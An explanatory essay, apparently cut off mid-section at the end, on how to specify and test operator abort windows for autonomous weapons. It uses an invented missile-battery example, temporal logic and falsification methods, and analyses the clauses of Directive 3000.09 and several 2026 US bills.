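# Operator abort windows and human intervention deadlines as testable requirements for autonomous weapons

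## What an abort window is and how a time requirement is tested

An operator abort window is the time in which a person supervising an automated weapon can still stop an attack. It opens when the system alerts the operator to an engagement and closes at the last moment when an abort can still prevent the harm. Since the mid-2000s, computer scientists have developed ways to write time requirements, such as a minimum number of seconds for the operator to act, as exact rules and to search simulations for runs that break them. One reason to use these methods for weapons is that Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but does not specify a number of seconds.

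### One engagement, second by second

In an invented example, a missile battery guards an airfield. It selects and engages targets by itself while one operator watches a screen and has an abort button, so it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

At second 0 the radar picks up an aircraft flying low toward the field. By second 4 the software has classified it as hostile and set a launch for second 16, and an alert appears on the operator's screen. She is reading another track and notices the alert at second 6. By second 11 she has worked out that the aircraft is on the route of a medical helicopter whose crew announced the flight earlier. She hesitates because wrongly aborting would also kill people, then decides to abort at second 13 and presses the button at second 14. The command takes one second to cross the radio link, and the launcher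 needs two more seconds to break off its firing sequence, so it would be safe at second 17, one second after the missile leaves.

| Stage | Clock | Seconds taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and classification | 0 to 4 | 4 |
| Alert | 4 | |
| Perception (noticing, then understanding) | 4 to 11 | 7 |
| Decision | 11 to 13 | 2 |
| Command | 13 to 14 | 1 |
| Link delay | 14 to 15 | 1 |
| Machine response | 15 to 17 | 2 |
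| Point of no return | 16 | |

The *point of no return* is the instant after which no command can stop the weapon's effect. Here it is the launch, but it comes later for a weapon that an operator can divert or destroy in flight. The *abort window* runs from the alert to the point of no return, so it is 16 − 4 = 12 seconds. The *response budget* is the sum of the delays in carrying out an abort. Here that is 10 seconds for the human (7 + 2 + 1), 1 for the link and 2 for the machine, or 13 seconds in total. The *window margin* is the window minus the budget. Here it is −1 second, and a negative margin means that the operator cannot act in time.

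The sum works only if the window ends when the abort must have taken effect at the launcher. If the window ended at the last useful press of the button, second 13, the budget would have to leave out the link and launcher delays to avoid counting them twice. The operator pressed the button two seconds before the launch, which was too late because the link and the launcher together needed three.

### Where the seconds come from

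Nuclear regulators have long done this accounting. In a fire, the staff of a power plant may have to leave the control room and operate valves by hand. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) explains how to judge whether they can do so in time. Its "available time" is equivalent to the abort window, running from the cue for an action to the harm that follows if nobody takes it. This is compared with the time needed for diagnosis and implementation. Implementation includes checking that the action has worked, which the battery's time budget leaves out, even though an operator has to wait for a return message to know that the launcher is safe.

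The regulator also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible. For it to be reliable, different crews must succeed repeatedly under varying conditions, which requires spare time for problems that a drill leaves out. The guidance lists locked doors, a stiff handwheel, smoke, and people who respond badly to wearing breathing apparatus. The 10 seconds taken by the operator in the example is therefore only one of a range of possible times, and a margin based on an average operator on a quiet day would overstate the time to spare. The regulator counts "tens of minutes, at most" as a short time and concedes that a simple yes-or-no analysis may not be possible for times this short, and an operator with 12 seconds has far less time than that.

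Two papers from 2026 make the same comparison in other units. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI models that write, defend and attack software, divides the decision window by the time a competent person needs for a review. If the ratio is below 1, a person cannot approve each action. In the battery's case, the link and the launcher use 3 of the 12 seconds, which leaves 9 for a person who needed 10, a ratio of 0.9. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) grades the time to intervene from 0 to 1, where 0 means that an action becomes irreversible as soon as it is observable, and 1 means that hours or more pass in between. This time is counted from when the deploying state could see the action, which may be well before anyone is alerted to it, so a system with poor alarms can get too high a grade. The grade can rank systems, but no single test run can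 fail until someone sets a threshold.

### Approval, veto and limits set beforehand

What a negative margin leads to depends on what the system does when the human stays silent.

If a person must approve each attack (the human is "in the loop"), no attack happens without a response, and a slow decision means a missed target. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) simulates a swarm of drones and ground vehicles and varies how long human authorisation takes. In the simulation, a mission starts about 12 seconds after the first observation of a threat. The time for deliberation is still limited, because each threat record expires after a set lifetime. A longer lifetime gives the person more time to decide but raises the risk of acting on stale evidence. The paper recommends setting the lifetime according to both the expected decision time and how often the sensors report.

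Abort windows matter most when a person supervises with a veto ("on the loop"), as the operator at the airfield did. The attack goes ahead if the person says nothing, and a late veto cannot stop it.

People can also set limits before they activate the weapon: which types of target it may attack, where, and for how long. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, published in 2020 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists controls on the weapon's parameters and on its environment of use alongside human supervision. A tester can also check a limit such as "no launch after minute 30", and the result doesn't depend on anyone's reaction time. But a limit covers only what the people who set it thought of, and a cap on duration would not have saved the helicopter.

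### From "timely" to a formula

Engineers have to write a deadline down precisely before they can test it, and ordinary requirements often state deadlines too vaguely. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) took 146 safety requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed and rewrote them in a structured language that a NASA tool turns into logic. "Timely" had to become "within 5 ticks" of the system's clock in one requirement and "within 30 seconds" in another. Someone had to choose these numbers, and they came from a specialist who had run dressing experiments in the laboratory. Clarifying the vague phrases took about ten hours of discussion with that specialist over ten weeks.

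The formulas speak about a *trace*, the time-stamped record of one run of a system, real or simulated. The table of the airfield engagement is a short trace. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about when things must or must not happen in a trace, and three of its operators go a long way:

- **Always.** The refrigerator stays below 5 degrees all night. One warm minute makes the statement false.
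- **Eventually within a time.** The lift doors open within ten seconds of its arrival. Any moment in those ten seconds will do.
- **Until.** The washing machine's door stays locked until the water has drained.

*Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) interprets "until" to mean that the second event must occur within the stated interval and the first condition must hold up to that point. If a rule says a machine's door must stay locked until the machine drains, a machine that never drains breaks the rule, even if its door stays locked forever.

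Engineers combine the operators. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, single out the response pattern: it is always the case that if one thing happens, another eventually follows. They also cite a European railway rule under which an emergency brake command stays in force until the train has come to a standstill and the driver has acknowledged it. With a deadline, the response pattern becomes a rule about switching off. Fainekos (2023), in *Testing "it" in an open world assumption*, has one for cars: always, if the driver turns cruise control off, it is off within a set time. Put a launcher in its place and the rule states a *guaranteed abort time*, the longest time the system may take to become safe after it receives an abort command:

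always (abort received → within 2 seconds, launcher safe)

The airfield trace satisfies this rule even though the abort failed. The command arrived at second 15 and the launcher was safe at second 17, but by then its missile was gone.

A stricter rule would forbid any launch after the operator presses the button. The trace violates this rule, but so would any real battery whose operator presses at the last instant, since links and launchers take time to respond. If the requirement allows for those delays and forbids only launches more than 3 seconds after the press, the launch at second 16 is permitted, because it came 2 seconds after the press. A rule about the start of the window, called a *timely alert*, catches the failure. It forbids a launch unless the alert has been on the screen for at least 13 seconds, and the battery gave the operator only 12.

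Such numbers are easy to leave out. Of the 117 distinct formal requirements in Chakraborty and colleagues' set, 70.1 percent use "immediately" or "before". For example, when the robot loses track of the user, it shall "immediately" have stopped moving. "Before" fixes an order without a duration, so an alert that appears a tenth of a second before a launch would pass. Sogokon and colleagues judged in 2023 that some rules could not yet be formalised at all, including those that refer to an operator of a certain skill being able to do something. A trace can record that an alert was on the screen and that a button was pressed, but not whether the person understood the alert, unless somebody adds an assumption.

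### How a search for violations works

*Falsification* is an automated search for a *counterexample*, a run that violates a stated property. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through the whole procedure on a small example, which can be applied to abort deadlines with little change.

Their simulator models a car with automatic transmission that starts at rest and drives for 50 seconds. The search can vary two inputs, the throttle and the brake. A pedal can move in infinitely many ways, so they specify the throttle's position at seven evenly spaced moments and the brake's at three, and the program fills in the rest. Each candidate drive is therefore a list of ten numbers. The property requires the speed to stay at or below 120 during the first 20 seconds.

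The program runs the simulator on one such list and obtains a trace. A monitor then computes the trace's *robustness*, which measures how far the run is from violating the property and is negative when the run violates it. For this property, the robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds. Full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards gives a peak of 119.6 and a robustness of +0.42, so the run narrowly satisfies the property. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and −0.21, so that list is a counterexample. Between runs, an optimiser uses the lists tried so far and their robustness to propose a new list that might have a lower value. The loop repeats until the robustness falls below zero or the tester runs out of simulations.

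The same method scores longer formulas. The score for "this and that" is the lower of the two scores. For "always", it is the lowest score over the interval, and for "eventually", the highest. These minima and maxima make the score change unevenly as the inputs vary, so optimisers usually treat the simulator as a black box and search by trial and error. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues, 2020) described essentially this loop, using a numerical optimiser, in work at Volvo and Chalmers University. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a large language model instead. It needed fewer simulations on average than the established tools on 14 of 21 benchmark properties, and on six it typically found a counterexample in the first run. The language model has an advantage because it can use the meaning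 of words such as "throttle", while a numerical optimiser works only with figures.

For the missile battery, the simulator would contain the radar, the link, the launcher and an *operator model*, which is the set of assumptions about human attention, delay and error that stands in for a person. The search could vary the aircraft's path, the link delay, and how long the operator takes to notice, understand and decide. The score could be the window margin, which was −1 in the engagement above. The result depends heavily on the ranges the tester sets for these variables. If the tester assumes that no operator ever takes more than 8 seconds and leaves the other numbers as they are, the margin never drops below +1 and no optimiser will find the failure.

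A counterexample also doesn't show how likely a failure is. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) separate three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur. A run that fails only because the simulated operator looks away for four minutes is a valid answer to the first task but may be too unlikely to matter in practice. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers have applied to aircraft collision avoidance, searches for the most likely failure.

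### When the search finds nothing

If the search runs ten thousand simulations and every score is positive, the tester has some evidence that the property holds, but not proof. The inputs vary continuously, so some drives or flight paths always go untested, and a violation may occur only in a narrow range between two that were tested. Proof would require working out every state the system can reach. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues note that this problem is undecidable in general for systems that mix software with physical motion, so engineers test instead. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues acknowledge that falsification applies more widely than proof but gives less rigorous guarantees.

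Statistics can quantify part of the remaining doubt. If a thousand independent random runs all pass, a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000 is still compatible with the results at 95 percent confidence. This bound does not apply to runs that an optimiser picked, because they are not a random sample. Fainekos, who works at Toyota, presents a method called Part-X for this situation. It divides the space of inputs into regions and estimates the probability that a violation exists even when the search has found none, where plain random sampling would return zero. Both figures describe only the simulator, so they do not account for a real link that is slower than the simulated one.

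A system can also meet a requirement in every test only because the situation the requirement covers never arose, which is called *vacuous satisfaction*. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) discuss the rule that every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement, which a system satisfies if no request ever occurs. Similarly, a thousand simulated engagements in which nobody presses the abort button will satisfy a requirement to abort within any given time of the button press, even a millisecond.

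Sometimes the formula itself is wrong. In a survey by Dokhanchi and colleagues, a participant with a background in formal logic had to express that at some time in the first 30 seconds a car's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. The participant instead wrote that at some time in the first 30 seconds, *if* the speed is over 100, *then* it stays there for 20 seconds. Every possible run satisfies this formula. If the speed is at or below 100 at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" condition is false at that moment and the formula counts as true. If the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, it stays there for 20 seconds from the start. The participant should have joined the two conditions with "and". Dokhanchi and colleagues built one check that catches many such formulas before any test, and another that finds traces that satisfy a rule vacuously. For abort rules, it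 already helps to take the cruder step of reporting, next to the pass rate, how many runs contained an abort and how many of those aborts came late enough to be difficult.

### Robustness in value and in time

The car's score of +0.42 measures robustness in value, meaning the speed could have been 0.42 higher at its peak before the verdict changed. This can be the wrong thing to measure for an abort. Suppose a launcher counts as safe once the voltage in its firing circuit is below 1 volt, which must happen within 2 seconds of the command. In one run the voltage drops to 0.2 volts after 0.1 seconds, and in another after 1.9 seconds. "Eventually" scores each run by its best moment in the interval, so both score 0.8, though the second came within 0.1 seconds of failing.

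*Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines robustness in time, which the voltage score doesn't measure, as the largest shift, earlier or later, that a signal can undergo before the verdict on the formula changes. The quick launcher could be delayed a further 1.9 seconds and still meet the requirement, and the slow one 0.1. The car also had little margin in time, because its speed passed 120 shortly after second 20, just outside the interval. The same drive shifted slightly earlier would have been a counterexample. *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization* (2026) treats the two kinds of robustness as separate quantities that a planner can improve, and gains robustness in time by making a condition hold for longer than the formula requires. Showing an operator an alert earlier than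 required also adds robustness in time.

The window margin is similar to robustness in time, except that a delay can shift the alert without shifting the launch, or the reverse. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) allows for this by letting each condition in a formula shift separately, and gives an example in which the conditions can move by up to two time steps in either direction without changing the verdict. This is a stronger guarantee than a two-second margin between an alert and a launch, which is used up if the alert comes one second late and the launch one second early.

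## Directive 3000.09, clause by clause

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch, which advocates a treaty on such weapons, no country had published so detailed a policy before. A revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a further update.

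Both versions use many terms for time but quantify none of them. The work needed to turn a clause into a test depends on whether it describes the weapon's behavior, an action the operator could take, or a person's mental state.

### Finish within bounds, or stop and ask

Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) of the 2023 text translates most directly. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and a geographic area that fit what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input before continuing". This describes the weapon's behaviour, so a single trace can violate it. It contains two requirements, and the first is a deadline for reacting:

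always (outside the authorised time or area → within d seconds, engagement ended or operator asked)

In plain words, a weapon that has gone past its limits has d seconds to give up or to ask. The second requirement covers the words "before continuing":

always (operator asked → no release until the operator answers)

A weapon that requests operator input, receives no reply and never fires complies with the policy, but it would fail a test that uses the strict "until". The formula needs a weaker "until", which is also true in this case.

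In the Department of Defense's 2012 text, the weapon had only to "seek" operator input. Suppose a loitering munition (a drone that circles an area looking for a target) leaves its authorised area, sends a query over a jammed link, waits ten seconds and attacks. Read literally, the 2012 text allows this because the munition sought input before continuing, but the 2023 text does not. The 2023 text also added the geographic limit, which Human Rights Watch counts as an improvement.

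A tester still has to decide when a weapon becomes "unable" to finish within its limits. Suppose the authorisation runs out at minute 20, and at minute 18 the munition begins an attack run that takes three minutes. Under the first formula the clock starts at minute 20, when the munition is a minute from its target, even though it was already unable to finish in time at minute 18. A stricter formula would start the clock when the predicted finish first falls outside the limit. For the area limit, the tester must similarly choose between the munition's logged position and its true position. If an enemy spoofs the munition's satellite navigation, the log may place it inside the area when it is outside. In a simulation the tester knows the true position, so the rule should use that.

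Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, single out the terminate-or-ask clause in the 2012 version of the directive. They write that most of that version concentrates on how people design a weapon. This clause also makes the weapon depend on a person during the engagement, which they call direct control.

But limits on time and area do not capture everything a commander intended. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered. If the swarm searches for individual tanks within its authorised area and time, it satisfies both formulas, although the search arguably no longer reflects the judgment made in selecting the original formation.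 A tester could add a rule about targets, but only if the commander had said beforehand whether the tanks would still be valid targets if the formation scattered.

### Showing the operator what is coming

Paragraph 1.2.a(3) requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that gives them "transparent feedback on system status", and that provides clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2023 text adds that the interface can, for example, indicate which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. Showing what the system is about to do comes close to an alert, but the paragraph does not require an alert before a weapon fires and so sets no minimum time for one.

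A timely alert fills that gap:

always (release → the alert for that engagement has been on the screen for the last W seconds)

Whenever the weapon fires, the tester must check that the alert was on the screen throughout the preceding W seconds. Equivalently, whenever the alert is not on the screen, the weapon may not fire during the next W seconds. The second version makes it clear that if the alert disappears, even for a moment, the W-second wait starts again.

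The words "for that engagement" prevent an old alert about a different aircraft from satisfying the rule. The rule still covers each engagement separately, so if ten aircraft approach the airfield together and the battery shows ten alerts for 13 seconds each, every launch passes. But an operator who needs 10 seconds per aircraft would need 100 seconds to deal with them all. W would therefore have to grow with the number of simultaneous alerts, or a separate rule would have to cap that number.

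Feedback on status has a timed version too:

always (launcher changes state → within d seconds, the screen shows the new state)

The Department of Defense's 2023 text replaced the 2012 text's call for "traceable" feedback with "transparent" feedback. Testers may prefer "traceable", since they need a time-stamped record of what the screen showed. Another paragraph of the 2023 text partly makes up for the change by requiring technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit.

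### Ending an engagement

Two passages in the 2023 text concern stopping a weapon. "Governable", the last of five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020, calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The glossary defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system as one whose operators can intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The 2012 glossary had nearly the same definition under the name "human-supervised".

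The natural formula for both is a guaranteed abort time:

always (abort received before the point of no return → within d seconds, safe state)

The airfield battery satisfied a rule of this kind and still fired, because "safe" described only the launcher. The policy is about engagements, so a better definition of "safe" is that no weapon is on its way to the target. The airfield trace fails under that definition because the abort arrived at second 15 and the missile left at second 16. To allow for the machine's own delay, the rule should cover only aborts that arrive at least d seconds before the point of no return. The airfield abort came too late to count under this limit, so the rule works only in combination with the timely alert, with d included in W.

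Disengaging and deactivating need separate values of d. The battery took two seconds to break off one launch. Shutting down the whole battery might take longer and would leave the airfield undefended against the next aircraft.

The glossary defines its limit as a level of damage, so a tester has to convert it into a time. If a missile is heading for a medical helicopter, any hit is unacceptable and the point of no return is the launch. If a swarm is attacking a depot next to a village, the commander may accept some damage, and the point of no return comes later, when nothing can keep the total below the threshold. That threshold could come from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent, which the glossary's entry on unintended engagements uses to judge whether collateral damage is unacceptable. Someone still has to apply these standards to a particular target to get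 a figure.

The hardest part of the definition to meet may be the requirement that operators can step in after the weapon has failed. The glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. If jamming blocks the abort command, the launcher never receives it, and a formula that starts the clock at receipt holds vacuously even though the abort failed. The clock would have to start when the operator presses the button, or another rule would have to cover a lost link.

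The Department of Defense's 2012 text had such a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Those on uncrewed platforms had to be designed so that they would not select and engage new targets by themselves when communications degraded or failed:

always (link degraded or lost → no engagement of a target that no operator has selected)

This was probably the most testable sentence in either version, since a test team can cut a link and observe what the weapon does. The 2023 text leaves it out. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies something similar, because a weapon meant to choose its own targets once the link fails would not meet that definition. But a definition based on what a weapon is "intended" to do is harder to test than a rule about a specific event.

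Whether operators can stop a weapon in time also affects how much review it needs. Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or vessels against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which leave operators the least time, if the weapons engage materiel and not people. The airfield battery would presumably qualify. But with a window margin of −1 second, its operator could not end the engagement before the harm, so its claim to be operator-supervised is weak, and without that status it would need the full review. The 2023 text calls for written documentation whenever officials decide that a weapon is exempt, and a measured margin would be an obvious item to include.

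### Why one run cannot show an ability

Terminate-or-ask is about events, while "Governable" and the glossary definition are about what an operator *could* do at any moment. Suppose the battery correctly shoots down an attacking drone and the operator never touches the abort button. The trace doesn't show whether she could have stopped the launch, because it would look the same if the button were disconnected.

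The temporal logic used so far is linear: it treats a trace as a single line of events. Branching-time logic treats each moment as a fork with many possible continuations, and a formula can then speak of what happens on some continuation or on all of them. A first attempt at the glossary's definition might be:

at every moment from the alert to the cut-off: on some continuation, the engagement ends without harm

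This is too weak, because the harmless continuation might be one in which the missile's motor fails. The formula has to include the operator's action:

at every moment from the alert to the cut-off: the operator has an action after which, on every continuation, the engagement ends safely within d seconds

The cut-off is the last moment when a button press can still work. Computer scientists developed alternating-time temporal logic for statements of this form, in which one player can force a result whatever the others do.

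A test team can get much of the same information by comparing runs. Most simulators can save their state, so the tester can go back to any second of an uneventful engagement, press the abort button and let a copy of the run continue with the same aircraft and random noise. In the airfield engagement, a press from second 4 to second 13 prevents the launch, and a later press does not. Nobody can rewind a live trial, so the team would have to repeat the engagement with aborts at different moments and accept that no two repetitions are identical.

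The copies test the button, though, and the directive is concerned with the operator. In one copy she presses at second 5 and the battery stops, but in the original run she did not notice the alert until second 6. She needed ten seconds, and the button worked for only nine. To test her ability, the tester may count only presses that a real person could have made, and must use the operator model to identify them.

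Comparing runs also makes the guaranteed abort time more useful. A single run without an abort satisfies the formula vacuously. If the tester forces an abort at every tenth of a second across the window, and repeats this with a weak link, a jammed link and a faulty launcher, then the formula holding in every run is reasonable evidence that the machine can be stopped.

### States, updates and adversaries

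Section 3 of the Department of Defense's 2023 text contains its testing rules, which also apply to weapons that are exempt from senior review. They rely on two technical terms. An operating state is a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. The state transition matrix describes the system's ability to move from one operating state to another. A simplified matrix for the airfield battery, with times added, could look like this:

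| Current state | Can it become safe? | Can it launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Yes | Only after a firing sequence |
| Firing sequence | Yes, within 2 seconds | Yes, 12 seconds after the alert |
| Missile in flight | No | Already launched |

An entry in the matrix records that a transition is possible, which a single trace cannot show. The matrix also shows the point of no return, a state with no route back to "safe", before anyone runs a test. However, the directive does not require the matrix to include times, and without them a launcher that takes a minute to become safe looks the same as one that takes two seconds.

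The matrix matters most when software changes. In 2012 the department required regression testing after changes, to check that new software had not broken something that used to work. The 2023 text instead requires the "best-available DoD means and methods", with automated tools such as modelling and simulation "whenever feasible". In both versions the aim is to show that a change has not degraded "critical safety features", which neither glossary defines. If abort time counted as such a feature, testers could rerun thousands of simulated aborts after each update.

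Weapons that use machine learning need this most. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) points out that a small change in training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret, and that testing a retrained model can take longer than building its successor. Suppose an update makes the battery's classifier more accurate but one second slower, and the launch stays at second 16. The alert now appears at second 5, so the window shrinks to 11 seconds and the margin drops from −1 to −2, but a test that measured only accuracy would record an improvement.

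The 2023 text requires tests to show, before a weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it "with sufficient rapidity" to correct unintended behaviour. It has no matching requirement to demonstrate how quickly an operator can stop the weapon.

The directive also requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries", and the 2023 text adds that these adversaries take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". A falsification tool can simulate an adversary by choosing the flight paths and jamming that reduce the margin most. If the search fixes every input in advance, like the list of ten pedal positions for the simulated car, the simulated adversary cannot adapt. A real attacker might start jamming only after noticing the battery's radar. The search therefore also has to vary the attacker's rules for reacting, and experts have to say which reactions are practicable.

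Under the 2012 text, testing would "ensure" that weapons behaved in these ways. The 2023 text replaces this with "sufficient confidence", which Human Rights Watch criticises as weaker. It is a weaker promise to the public, but it is more realistic for testers because a search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists. The level of confidence that counts as sufficient is another number that still has to be set.

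### Who would have to supply the numbers

The directive names several offices that could fill these gaps. The under secretary of defense for research and engineering oversees metrics for developmental testing and the writing of "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. The under secretary also works with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer on testable requirements for the AI principles, including "Governable". The director of operational test and evaluation oversees the standards for realistic trials. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assesses military requirements, including a weapon's key performance figures. The military departments, such as the Army and the Navy, design the interfaces and certify that operators have had the right training.

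None of these duties mentions a time limit for an abort, so the last column below is an inference from each office's general responsibilities.

| Clause in the 2023 text | Candidate rule | Missing numbers | Who could supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement within intended time and area | Outside the bounds → within d seconds, end or ask | The bounds; d | The commander for the bounds; the military department for d |
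| Understandable interface with status feedback | Release → alert shown for the last W seconds | W | The military department, from trials with trained operators, under the test director's standards |
| "Governable" | Abort received in time → within d seconds, safe state | d | The under secretary for research and engineering, with the AI officer |
| Operator-supervised weapon | At every moment up to the cut-off, an abort would end the engagement safely | The damage threshold; the cut-off | The commander, under the rules of engagement, for the threshold; the test director for the cut-off |
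| Reprogramming with "sufficient rapidity" | Unintended behaviour found → corrected and retested within D days | D | The military department, with the test director |

Dividing the work between AI and non-AI elements complicates aborts, which involve both. At the airfield, the link and the launcher are non-AI. The operator's delay depends on training and interface design. The classifier may well use AI, and its speed determines how early the alert appears. Each office could meet its own target while the abort margin was still negative, and no clause makes any one office responsible for the total time.

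Outsiders have little chance of finding out whether anyone has set such numbers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the review. According to Human Rights Watch, a spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. Having a policy also does not guarantee that programmes follow it. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that, according to officials, the department's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines.

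### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who decides. The US government has defended the vagueness as deliberate. In a 2016 statement that Just Security recounts, the US Mission to the United Nations said the appropriate level changes with a weapon's operating environment.

This is a good argument against a single figure for all weapons. A 13-second alert might suit a missile battery, but it would be too long for a ship's gun facing a missile ten seconds away and needlessly short for a drone that circles for hours. The argument is much weaker against setting a figure for each weapon and each environment in which commanders plan to use it. The directive already provides for "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous functions, which presumably also differ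 between weapons.

Specifying a time for each weapon would still guarantee operators only the time to exercise judgment. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation's argument at UN talks on autonomous weapons that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgment, if any. The delegation added that automation can itself be a way to implement judgment. On this view, an operator given a 60-second alert may not have thought about the target, and a weapon with no abort window may still reflect the judgment of the people who set its limits before activation.

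The department also removed several references to "control" in 2023. An unnamed official told civil society groups at a briefing that this was for technical accuracy, because people had asked how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act. The change probably matters less than it appears, as many of the deleted passages were about unauthorised people taking control of a weapon. But the distinction between judgment and physical act is useful for testing, because only the physical act appears in a trace.

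In *A human touch*, Saxon (2016) predicts that the increasing speed of autonomous technology and the pressure for military advantage will eventually make the "appropriate levels" standard ineffective and irrelevant. As engagements get faster, the abort window shrinks, but people do not get much quicker at noticing and deciding. At some point, no value of W gives the operator enough time and still lets the weapon fire before the threat arrives. Officials could approve such a weapon under the present wording by concluding that very little judgment during the engagement is "appropriate" at that speed. Under a numerical requirement, the weapon would fail its test, and officials would have to find a way to detect threats earlier or stop describing it as operator-supervised.

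## The bills and treaty texts of 2026: duties to intervene without a deadline

In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, and members of Congress began introducing bills to put human oversight of autonomous weapons into law. None of the four bills compared below gives a number of seconds for stopping an attack. Some of their clauses are still precise enough to test, but a weapon with no abort window could satisfy others.

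### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House memorandum of 5 June gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue the update. It also required a review every year. In late July, Just Security still treated the update as pending. The 2023 clauses, which several of the bills copy, may therefore no longer be the department's current policy.

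The update has to fit the memorandum's general policy, under which military AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The airfield battery would meet this definition, because an operator who shuts it down after it has hit the helicopter has taken corrective action. The definition of reliability is more useful to a tester because it requires a system to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Under that definition, a launcher that takes three seconds to abort is unreliable if the weapon's requirements specify two.

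The memorandum also requires officials to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. An abort link therefore has to reject false commands, and the time it takes to check each command counts toward the response budget. A trial with these checks switched off would understate the abort time.

Defense and intelligence officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. A timed abort test would fit among these methods, but the memorandum allows officials to classify them and calls for publishing them only "where appropriate".

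### Four bills

U.S. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682) on 4 June. On 8 June, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), and Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (S. 4707). Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* dates from July.

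| Bill | What it requires | Could a weapon fail a test of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Mechanisms to "intervene in or terminate the use of force", with two qualifiers | Only if officials first decide that the duty applies to the weapon |
| Schiff, on limits | Termination of any engagement that cannot stay within its designated time, area and targets | Yes, if it strikes outside them |
| Schiff, on lost links | No attack by an uncrewed platform on targets that no operator has selected | Yes |
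| Coons and Reed | "A means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system | Only if it has no such means |
| Beyer | Procedures to identify who is responsible for terminating force | No, only the paperwork could fail |

### "When appropriate given system design"

Under Kelly's bill, the Secretary of Defense must ensure that operators can intervene only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the weapon needs the mechanism only "when appropriate given system design". A tester would have to write both qualifiers into the formula:

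always (a stop is practicable and suits the design, and an operator orders it → within d seconds, force ended)

The maker of the airfield battery could remove the abort button, arguing that the targets arrive too fast for anyone to intervene. On a literal reading, the battery would then comply, because the condition that intervention be appropriate given the design would never be met. This resembles vacuous satisfaction, but the tester can't fix it by adding runs in which somebody aborts, because the designer controls whether the condition can ever be met.

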